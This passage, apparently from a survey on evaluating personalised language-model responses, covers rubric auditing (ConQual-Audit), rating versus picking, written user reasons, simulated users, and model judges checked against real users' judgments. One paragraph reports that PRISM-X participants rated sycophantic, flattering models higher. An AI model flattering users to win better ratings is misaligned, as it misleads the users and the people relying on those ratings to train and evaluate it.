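Nobody can compare M(C) with A directly, because nobody observes all of A. Li and colleagues' method, ConQual-Audit, searches for counterexamples instead. It needs a stated preference and a reference answer, which a language model turns into short statements such as "The response does not recommend protein powder". The audit then has three steps:

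1. **Remove duplicates.** If two criteria have the same meaning, the later one goes.
2. **Look for unnecessary criteria.** For each criterion, the model writes an answer that breaks it but meets all the others. If a model judge finds that this answer still fits the preference and the reference, the criterion was unnecessary and the audit removes it.
3. **Look for missing criteria.** The model writes an answer that meets every criterion but goes against the preference or the reference. If the judge agrees that this answer is unacceptable, the model proposes up to three new criteria to exclude it.

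In the second and third steps, a verifier confirms that each counterexample meets the criteria it is meant to meet and breaks those it is meant to break before the judge sees it. The reference must also satisfy any new criterion based on it. The model gets two attempts at each counterexample, and if both fail, the list of criteria stays the same. A criterion can therefore survive either because it is necessary or because the model failed to produce a valid counterexample.

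*RubricArmor* (2026) applies a similar idea to general tasks, using adversarial answers to expose faulty criteria. It also checks that the revised criteria still allow alternative correct solutions.

Li and colleagues illustrate their audit with a user who dislikes physical sports and wants ideas for team building. The reference answer suggests non-physical alternatives, such as problem-solving exercises or creative collaborations. The model derived four criteria from the preference and the reference answer, including one that required creative collaborations. A proposal for a "Team Sports Day" failed two criteria related to sports but met the other two, and its score of 2/4 was just enough to pass.

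The audit then removed the criterion about creative collaborations because an answer without them could still be fully acceptable. The sports day now met one of three criteria and failed.

In this example, the unnecessary criterion caused a false acceptance, whereas the formal account links such criteria to false rejections. The difference arises because the evaluator accepts a response that meets only half the criteria, so an irrelevant criterion that a bad response happens to meet can lift it over the threshold. If the evaluator required every criterion to be met, adding another could not cause a bad response to be accepted. The evaluator could have rejected the sports day without an audit by requiring more than half the criteria, or by giving the user's dislike of sports more weight than the rest.

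### Measured error rates

Li and colleagues compared ConQual-Audit with nine other methods on PrefEval and on three tasks from LaMP, an earlier benchmark with short answers. Each LaMP task had ten valid and 20 invalid answers for each of 100 users. The valid answers were all paraphrases of the correct one, while half the invalid answers were negations and half were wrong in other ways. For PrefEval, a language model answered one question for each of 100 users twice, once with the user's preference and once without it. The researchers counted the answers written without the preference as invalid.

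The table gives results for ConQual-Audit and four of the other methods. BLEU counts shared word sequences, and BERTScore compares word meanings by embedding similarity. The researchers used these two metrics only on LaMP.

| Method | LaMP: valid answers rejected | LaMP: invalid answers accepted | PrefEval: valid answers rejected | PrefEval: invalid answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 65% | 14% | – | – |
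| BERTScore | 0% | 100% | – | – |
| ExPerT | 92% | 1% | 97% | 4% |
| PREF | 26% | 25% | 2% | 100% |
| ConQual-Audit | 13% | 29% | 15% | 28% |

ConQual-Audit's two error rates averaged 21 per cent on each benchmark, the lowest average of any method. The next lowest averages were PREF's 25 per cent on LaMP and a model judge's 29 per cent on PrefEval. ConQual-Audit still accepted more than a quarter of the invalid answers, and on LaMP it accepted slightly more than PREF did.

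Some of the most striking failures are due to the threshold. BERTScore gave valid answers an average of 0.95 and invalid ones 0.92, so with a threshold of 0.5 everything passed. But if we draw one valid and one invalid answer at random, BERTScore gives the valid one the higher score 74 per cent of the time. (This probability is called the AUC, and guessing gives 50 per cent.)

PREF has the same problem on PrefEval, where its scores average 0.92 for valid answers and 0.81 for invalid ones, with an AUC of 79 per cent. Invalid answers usually score lower than valid ones but still high enough to be accepted, which is how PREF could accept all of them here and still pick the best of four answers more than 90 per cent of the time in its own test. It used an average of about five criteria per question, so an answer that failed only the personal one would score roughly 0.8 if all the criteria counted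 equally.

A higher threshold would therefore have helped both methods. ConQual-Audit also separated valid from invalid answers best when measured by AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. Its AUC was 90 per cent on LaMP, six percentage points above PREF's, and 88 per cent on PrefEval.

ExPerT's AUC was only 53 to 54 per cent, so a different threshold would not have made it accurate. The comparison was hardly fair, though, because ExPerT is designed for references that are long texts by the user, and the references in this test were short answers or abstract descriptions of what a good answer should do.

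### Paraphrases and constructed mistakes

All the valid answers on LaMP have the same meaning as the reference, so the 13 per cent rate of false rejections applies only to rewordings. BLEU, which measures word overlap, wrongly rejects 65 per cent of even those. The test included no valid answers that take a different approach, as the strengthening plan does for the runner, so it could not show whether ConQual-Audit rejects such answers much more often.

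On PrefEval, the labels depend on how the model produced each answer. A model that hasn't read that a user dislikes fish may still recommend a vegetable dish, and the test would count that answer as invalid. Some of the 28 per cent of false acceptances may therefore be correct. ConQual-Audit's error rates on PrefEval also have margins of error of seven to nine percentage points, because the test used only 100 valid and 100 invalid answers.

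*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) created the difference between valid and invalid answers more deliberately. For each question in LaMP-QA, a model wrote one answer that met the asker's criteria and another that avoided them. For meeting the criteria, annotators rated the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

But the answers that avoided the criteria were also rated less helpful in general, averaging 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the others. The best model judge chose the right answer 72 to 76 per cent of the time without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues suggest that personal criteria partly overlap with what everyone wants. A method can therefore do well on constructed mistakes by recognising a generally weaker answer.

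### One model in every role

One small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote ConQual-Audit's criteria and counterexamples, verified them, and judged whether the counterexamples were acceptable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that its errors in these roles are correlated. If the model treats running as the only valid way to begin a running plan, it is unlikely to write a strengthening plan as a counterexample, and it might reject one if it did. Models also tend to miss answers that ignore the user. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), both human annotators recognised 94.4 per cent of these failures, while the best model recognised 63.9 per cent.

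Using a larger model, or a different model for each role, would reduce this risk, but the judge would still use the preference and the reference to decide what is acceptable. If the reference is the walk-and-jog plan that the runner once picked, the judge could reject the strengthening plan because it differs from that reference, and the audit would then keep the criterion about running in the first week. An audit can remove criteria that are narrower than the reference, but it cannot detect that the reference itself is too narrow.

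Li and colleagues say that their method does not apply to open-ended requests without a reference answer and an explicit preference. That rules out the runner's question if she has typed only a few words and the evaluator has only her history. Access to a reference also gives ConQual-Audit an advantage over PREF, which builds its criteria without one.

To find out whether the audit could help other methods, the researchers applied it to the criteria from ExPerT and PREF on PrefEval.

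| | ExPerT before | ExPerT after | PREF before | PREF after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Valid answers rejected | 96% | 94% | 2% | 3% |
| Invalid answers accepted | 4% | 4% | 100% | 89% |
| AUC | 53% | 45% | 82% | 78% |

The audit barely changed ExPerT's error rates, and ExPerT's AUC fell below chance. PREF accepted fewer invalid answers after the audit, but still accepted most of them. (PREF's AUC before the audit is slightly higher here than in the main comparison.) Li and colleagues attribute the falls in AUC to unstable scoring, because PREF's judge repeated only 77 per cent of its decisions on criteria that had not changed. When they held those decisions fixed, PREF's AUC rose from 82 to 84 per cent. Unstable scoring is a poor explanation for ExPerT's fall, because its judge repeated 99.8 per cent of its decisions.

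These small gains suggest that much of ConQual-Audit's lead comes from its initial criteria rather than the audit. The audit also raised the number of tokens needed to evaluate a PrefEval response from 3,400 to 12,600, though evaluators can reuse the audited criteria for other answers to the same question.

### Real counterexamples from the user's past

A user's history can sometimes supply counterexamples to a criterion that don't depend on a model's judgement. Suppose the runner once asked how to get back to swimming after a shoulder injury, and was happy with a plan that began with a month of exercises. That is good evidence against a general criterion that she needs to start her sport in the first week. Qiu and colleagues use the same logic when they remove criteria that a user's own texts fail. Even a single pick can be a counterexample, because the response only has to be acceptable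 to her, not the best possible. But the evaluator needs to know that she found it acceptable and wasn't just choosing the least bad option.

Finding missing criteria requires examples of responses that would not suit her. P-Check's training treats the responses she passed over as unsuitable, but she may have passed over several that would have been fine. Her past picks are therefore more useful for removing criteria than for adding them. Arena votes in which a user rated both responses as bad would be better evidence for adding criteria.

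## Asking users for more, and using models in their place

Arena voters can reject both responses only because the site has a button for it. Most evaluations collect less feedback than users could easily give. While the runner is still looking at the four plans, an evaluator could ask her for several things besides a pick, and could follow up later.

| Request | What it could add to her pick | Extra work for her |
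|---|---|---|
| Rate every plan | How the three plans she passed over compare | A few more judgments |
| Mark every plan that would do | That the strengthening plan would also suit her | Up to four yes-or-no answers |
| Allow "none of these" | Whether she is settling for the least bad plan | One more option to consider |
| Say how much better the winner is | That the top two are almost tied | One click |
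| Give a reason | That she wanted soft ground, not a shorter text | A sentence or two |
| Edit the winner | What would make it fully right for her | Several minutes |
| Judge new responses later | Whether a plan that begins in a pool would suit her | Another session |

Several of these requests add little work because reading the responses takes most of the time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose the better of two long responses. They took 455 seconds, 9 per cent longer, when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. With short chatbot replies, the extra steps would probably make up a larger share of the time.

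### Marks, ratings and a way to reject everything

If the runner has to pick one plan, her answer leaves open nine of the 16 possible combinations of suitable and unsuitable plans. If she could answer "none of these" but picked the walk-and-jog plan, eight would remain. The combination this rules out is the one in which no plan suits her and the stored answer is a false acceptance. If she marked every plan that suited her, and judged correctly, only one combination would remain.

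Asking users to mark each system's own responses would also have ranked systems A and B correctly. A's responses suited the user 90 per cent of the time and B's 50 per cent, but B matched the stored pick more often. With about 20 marked responses per system, an evaluator would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing closer systems, such as two whose responses suit the user 80 and 75 per cent of the time, would take about 1,100 marked responses from each.

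The best-known collection of ratings is PRISM, the earlier study whose participants Kirk and colleagues invited back for PRISM-X. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants typed their own prompts, saw up to four responses, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on it. The study collected 68,371 ratings.

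The researchers preferred ratings to picks partly because an evaluator can turn ratings into a ranking but not the reverse. Ratings also show how strongly someone feels. The researchers point out that the responses in a set may all be poor, all be good, or differ widely, and that a pick looks the same in every case.

Ratings have drawbacks too. The researchers acknowledge that using a slider takes more thought than making a choice, which adds noise, and that two people's scores are hard to compare. The slider doesn't mark where a response becomes good enough, so a satisfied user and a disappointed one could both give a 60. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that even a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. Asking "would this do?" at least states the threshold, but it doesn't record how strongly users feel.

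Evaluators can also combine comparisons with ratings. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* presents a statistical model in which rating one item changes the estimates for other items that people have compared with it. Suppose the runner prefers the walk-and-jog plan to the strengthening plan, and then says that the strengthening plan is acceptable. The evaluator can infer that the walk-and-jog plan is acceptable too, without asking about it.

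A finer scale can reveal small differences that rankings miss. In PRISM-X, participants rated the model fine-tuned on their own preferences 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale than the one fine-tuned on everyone's. That difference was statistically significant, while the difference in how often people ranked each model first was not. Kirk and colleagues collected subscription bids of $0 to $10 a week, and people offered $0.43 more on average for the model fine-tuned on their own preferences than for the unmodified one. A bid of zero has a clearer meaning than a point on a slider, although nobody had to pay.

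Simpler scales can also record how strongly a user prefers a response. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could say with one click whether a response was slightly or much better. But if the runner called the walk-and-jog plan slightly better, the evaluator would still not know whether both plans were good or both were bad.

Asking users to rate every response is affordable. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or £10.50 each. That comes to about 23 pence per rating, and the payment also covered a background survey and written comments. *Same Words, Different Judgments* suggests that people can rate responses for up to an hour without a drop in the quality of their ratings.

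Observing people's behaviour takes even less effort, but it is a poor substitute for asking them what they prefer. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each participant spoke to first and how much they wrote to each one. With four models to choose from, the favourite inferred from this behaviour matched the favourite from ratings, rankings or bids only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time.

More detailed feedback does not remove biases that affect every answer a user gives. In PRISM-X, people gave higher ratings to sycophantic models, which flattered them or agreed too readily. After adjustment for length and other traits, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. The runner might sincerely give her best rating to a plan that praises her fitness and lets her run too soon.

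### Written reasons, tested against the same user's judgments

At the end of each PRISM conversation, participants were asked what an ideal interaction would look like and what was missing, and they wrote an average of 29 words. An evaluator can use a question like this to learn about responses the user never saw. For example, the runner might write that she had hoped to start in a swimming pool.

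Writing a comment may even feel easier than making more choices. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), participants watched videos of an assistive robot and gave feedback in several ways. They found free comments, spoken or typed, less demanding than repeatedly choosing between two options, and used 73 words on average. However, judging a robot's movements is quite different from judging text.

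People can invent reasons, as Wu's participants did for choices they had never made. A good test of a user's reasons is whether they help someone predict that user's other judgments. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Bespoke*, with real users and real histories.

Thirty people each used a new Google account for three weeks of everyday searches and chats with Gemini, producing 2,870 sessions, about three quarters of them searches. Each person then wrote five short questions and, for each, a longer statement of what they wanted to know. Gemini generated several other things the person might have meant by each question, then wrote one response for the stated need and one for each alternative. The person scored every response from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether it met the need, its depth, its tone and its style of explanation. They also explained their scores in written comments.

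One user asked what digital literacy is and why it matters. They gave one response 4 out of 5 for meeting their need because it left out the synonyms and antonyms they wanted, and they also complained about its emoji. They gave another response 2 because it was mostly about unequal access to technology. If the user had only picked the better response, the record would have shown only that they preferred the first to the second, and a later system might have learned to copy the emoji.

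Kim and colleagues then had GPT-5 predict users' judgments of 300 responses that were not among its examples. The table shows how closely its scores followed the users' scores, averaged over the four criteria, and how often its comments made the same point as theirs.

| What the judge read | Correlation with users' scores | Comments that matched |
|---|---|---|
| The question and response | 0.46 | 35% |
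| Also the user's stated need and scores for other responses | 0.81 | 78% |
| Also the user's comments on those responses | 0.85 | 87% |

The comments helped on all four criteria, and most on explanation style, where the correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.78. So users' reasons did contain information that their scores lacked. (GPT-5 also decided whether two comments matched, so the last column is less reliable.)

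The larger jump, from 0.46 to 0.81, came from adding the stated need and the scores at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the scores are at the right level. If a judge scored every response one point too high, the correlation would stay the same, but the judge would accept too many bad responses.

In this test, the judge had always seen the user's scores for other responses to the same question. It could therefore use the runner's scores for four plans to predict her score for a fifth, which is what an evaluator needs when a new system answers her running question. But the test does not show how well the judge would do on her next question, about cycling, if she hadn't scored any answers to it.

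The method is also demanding. Kim and colleagues recruited only people who used search and AI chatbots at least once or twice a day, and participants reviewed their own feedback three times. Thirty people produced 150 questions in three weeks, whereas the LaMP-QA test set has 2,830 questions extracted from forum posts.

### What users change

*Bespoke* also includes an answer to each question that Gemini drafted and then revised, using the user's scores and comments, until the user gave it 5 out of 5 on every criterion. This answer certainly belongs to the acceptable set, while an answer the user was forced to pick may not.

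It is still only one answer. Kim and colleagues split it into separate factual claims and measured how many each system's response contained. The best of six systems covered only 31 per cent. Some of the missing claims were probably important to the user, but a good response that took another approach would also have missed many of them.

An edit can also be hard to interpret. Balepur and colleagues built a research assistant that infers a profile from papers the user selects, proposes ways to tailor a report, and then writes it. Users can edit the profile and the proposals. One participant avoided complex proposals until the system had shown that it "understood the basics". The researchers note that such edits reflect both what users want and what they think the system can do.

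### What interviews found that offline tests had missed

Balepur and colleagues first tested their system without real users, pairing 200 research questions with synthetic ones. A model judge checked, for example, whether reports cited papers correctly and followed the chosen proposals, and the system did well. They then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each, paying them $30 to $40 an hour. The participants brought their own papers and questions and thought aloud as they used the system.

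Participants were satisfied with 73 per cent of the 1,044 items they judged. Their most common complaints were that the proposals would narrow the report too much and that the reports were vague. Other problems would be nearly impossible to find without asking users. Some participants considered a statement in their profile accurate but unimportant, while others rejected a proposal because they doubted that the system could carry it out.

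A pilot study had already hinted at the contrast with the model judges. When judges read a synthetic user's profile, they preferred personalised proposals to generic ones more than 90 per cent of the time. Five real users liked roughly 60 per cent of each kind. The pilot was tiny and measured approval, not direct preference, but it showed no sign of the judges' large preference for personalised proposals.

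The researchers tested whether judges could have caught the problems from the interviews. They gave four judges descriptions of the problems, worked examples and the information the participants had seen. For every output that a participant had disliked, the test included two that the same person had liked. No judge did significantly better than always guessing "liked", which would have been right two thirds of the time.

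The judges' verdicts could still have had some value. A judge that caught 60 per cent of the disliked outputs and accepted 70 per cent of the liked ones would also be right two thirds of the time, and would be more useful than always guessing "liked", which would catch none of the disliked outputs. But an evaluator could not rely on such a judge to determine whether a particular user was satisfied. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts, or judges trained on more data, might do better.

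Interviews are also limited, because participants can say that a report looks useful but can't be sure that it will help with their research. The researchers suggest following users for longer and recording data such as how much time they spend and which citations they open. They recommend reserving the offline tests for things that a model can check reliably, such as citations.

### Going back to the user

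When a new system writes something the runner has never seen, the most direct way to judge it is to show it to her. This is the personal version of the proposal to replace MS MARCO's labels whenever a better passage turns up. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a way to reduce the work, in which the user compares their current favourite with one other response at a time. Each comparison involves only two responses, whereas choosing from dozens at once soon becomes impractical.

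In the runner's case, testing a new system would then take one comparison. If the new plan lost, the evaluator would also need to ask whether it would have been good enough.

Finding the same user again is harder, and most of PRISM's participants did not take part in PRISM-X. Developers may test dozens of versions of a system before releasing one, and they can't call people back for each version. A model could judge every version in an afternoon, including responses that no user has seen. In principle, it could identify every response the user would accept, provided that its judgments matched the user's.

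### Simulated users and described users

The 1,000 simulated users that Zollo and colleagues made for PersonalLLM by mixing ten reward models can score any response to any prompt. The score that simulated user i gives to response y to prompt x is

R_i(x, y) = w_1 RM_1(x, y) + w_2 RM_2(x, y) + … + w_10 RM_10(x, y)

where RM_1 to RM_10 are the scores from the ten reward models. The weights w_1 to w_10 are random for each user, never negative, and add up to one.

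These users disagree with each other a good deal, and a majority preferred the same response for only about half the prompts. When a reward model instead scored responses on behalf of 500 written descriptions of people, one response won a majority for nearly 90 per cent of prompts.

But no simulated user corresponds to a real person, and Zollo and colleagues say they don't claim to reproduce human behaviour closely. They found that the simulated users' answers to opinion surveys were distributed more like the American public's than several language models' answers were, but a realistic spread of opinion across a population isn't evidence about one person, such as the runner.

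The formula also limits which preferences the simulated users can have. If all ten reward models score the nine-week plan above the strengthening plan, every weighted average does too, so no simulated user could share the runner's preference for strengthening first, however many the researchers created.

A model can instead judge on behalf of a particular person by reading a description of them. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested this on PRISM by having GPT-4 read a description of each participant, choose between two responses, and then comparing its choice with the participant's own. GPT-4 agreed with the participant 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 58.7 per cent when it knew only where the person lived, so the rest of the description helped.

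Descriptions often contain nothing relevant to the question, so the model also had to state its confidence from 1 to 100. An evaluator can then ignore any verdict with a confidence below 80. On PRISM, GPT-4's remaining verdicts were right 90.8 per cent of the time, but they covered only 120 of 991 cases. The evaluator would still have to ask the user about the other 88 per cent, which probably include choices like the runner's, between two plans that both take her knee into account.

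Letting the models declare a tie worked less well because they rarely did so. Stated confidence was also not reliable for every model. On opinion questions, GPT-3.5 was right 56.8 per cent of the time when confident and 57.8 per cent when not. These models are now old, but the result is a good reason to test each new judge's confidence before relying on it.

PRISM-X includes a harder test, in which GPT-4o held its own conversations in a participant's role instead of reading the participant's. Its success at naming the participant's favourite model fell from 40.1 to 32.3 per cent, not far above chance. Kirk and colleagues found that the simulated users also chose different topics than the participants and were much more influenced by a response's position on the screen.

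### Judges that agree with outsiders

Researchers often check a model that stands in for a user against the judgments of other people. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that a model judge agreed with the majority of nine graduate students in 90 per cent of 419 comparisons. The students had read the same profiles as the judge, so both could have misread a user in the same way.

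People are not very good at judging on someone else's behalf. Dong and colleagues asked people to predict how someone would answer opinion questions from a description of them. The majority vote of three annotators was right on 63.3 per cent of 300 questions, about the same as GPT-4's 62.3 per cent. The strangers in the study by Zhang, Liu and August also agreed only modestly about which personalised responses were better.

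*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) suggests that the difficulty grows as prompts become more personal. On ordinary prompts, people and model judges agreed 89.5 per cent of the time. On personalised ones, agreement fell to 50 per cent between people and models and to 40 per cent between people. The sample was very small, but the annotators' feedback is consistent with these results. They had to read longer responses, keep track of more requirements, and judge from the perspective of a user whose tastes they might not share.

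Dropping the cases on which outsiders disagree can hide this problem in a benchmark. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had nine annotators choose between responses for 200 constructed people, and removed pairs with low agreement from the medium and hard levels. The best models of the time matched the annotators in about 80 per cent of the 8,298 remaining cases and about 71 per cent of the hard ones. The removed pairs may well have included the most personal choices, which only the users could have judged, had they been real.

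Models do much better when someone has already stated what to check. Judging whether a plan includes advice on swelling is much easier than guessing whether the runner would like the plan. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests assistants that operate a phone for the user, the judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7 per cent of individual criteria in 100 sampled runs.

### When the judge gets the direction wrong

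*PersEvalBench* tests whether judges can tell if a response uses the user's information properly, too little, or too much. Each of its 403 scenarios has a long dialogue followed by two responses, one correct and one with a deliberate fault. Some faulty responses can use the information both too little and too much, because they ignore a current need and follow an outdated one.

In one scenario, a mother has said repeatedly that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy and must avoid places with nuts. She then asks whether her daughter could use a gym's nutrition station. The faulty response ignores the allergy and recommends the station.

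The table shows results on 100 of the scenarios that two people also judged. (The public version of the paper leaves out individual results for a fifth judge, Claude Opus 4.6.)

| Judge | Caught: too little | Caught: too much | Caught: both | Correct responses faulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 70% | 71% | 26% |
| GLM-5 | 58% | 60% | 54% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58% | 53% | 54% | 11% |
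| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 33% | 29% | 1% |
| Average of two people | 94% | 56% | 81% | 5.5% |

People were far better than the models at noticing when a response had ignored the user, but no better than the stronger models at noticing when it had personalised too much. Across all 403 scenarios, the five judges described 26.6 per cent of the responses that personalised too little as personalising too much. The rate was still about 20 per cent after the researchers removed responses with a second fault that could explain the verdict.

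This mistake matters because developers use such verdicts to decide what to fix. If a plan ignored the runner's knee and the judge labelled it too personal, developers might make the system use her history even less. Highlighting the relevant parts of the dialogue helped the judges only slightly, so finding the information was not their main difficulty.

The judges did better when they saw the correct and faulty responses together, choosing the correct one 89.0 per cent of the time. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the correct one scored higher in 63.0 per cent of pairs, tied in 35.9 per cent and scored lower in about 1 per cent. Breaking the ties at random would make separate scoring right 81 per cent of the time and reduce the advantage of direct comparison from 26 percentage points to eight. A scale with more than five values might reduce it further.

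In practice, an evaluator rarely has a known correct response to compare with the new one. Two real responses might both ignore the runner's knee, and the judge would still have to prefer one.

A language model wrote the dialogues and responses, and each faulty response has only one intended fault, so the error rates could differ in real conversations. The official answers are also open to some dispute, because when two people decided how much each piece of information should matter, their agreed verdict matched the official one 86.3 per cent of the time.

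### Checking a stand-in with a few real judgments

A model standing in for users can judge far more responses than they can, but its errors may all be biased in the same direction, and having it judge more responses will not reveal that. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) recommends simulation for early development but not as a substitute for real users. It also found that adding more simulated people brought diminishing returns.

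An evaluator can use both by having the model judge every response and asking the users about a random sample. The sample then serves to correct the model's result:

corrected share = model's share on all responses + (users' share − model's share) on the sample

Suppose a model judge accepts 80 per cent of a system's 1,000 responses. The users who asked the questions then judge a random sample of 100 responses and accept 67, while the model accepts 82 of the same 100. The model's acceptance rate on the sample is 15 percentage points too high, so the corrected share for all 1,000 responses is 65 per cent.

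How much the model contributes depends on how often it disagrees with the users. If it accepted 20 responses that they rejected, and rejected five that they accepted, the margin of error on the corrected share would be about nine percentage points. That is the same margin as the users' 100 judgments would give alone, so the model's other 900 judgments would add nothing. If the two disagreed on only ten responses, the margin would fall to about six points. Reaching that margin with user judgments alone would take more than twice as many of them.

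The evaluator needs a separate sample for each system. A judge biased towards long answers might overrate one system by 15 points and another by only five, which could reverse their order. Each sample must also include high-confidence judgements, since these can still be wrong. A few open comments from users would also help, because yes-or-no answers would not have revealed most of the problems that Balepur and colleagues found.

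Checking whether a model represents one person takes many more judgments from that person. If the runner judged 20 responses and the model agreed with her on 16, its true rate of agreement could be from 56 to 94 per cent. She would have to judge about 250 responses to narrow that range to five points either way. An evaluator could reach 250 quickly by pooling judgments from many users, but that would measure the model's average agreement across them, and the model could still misjudge the runner.
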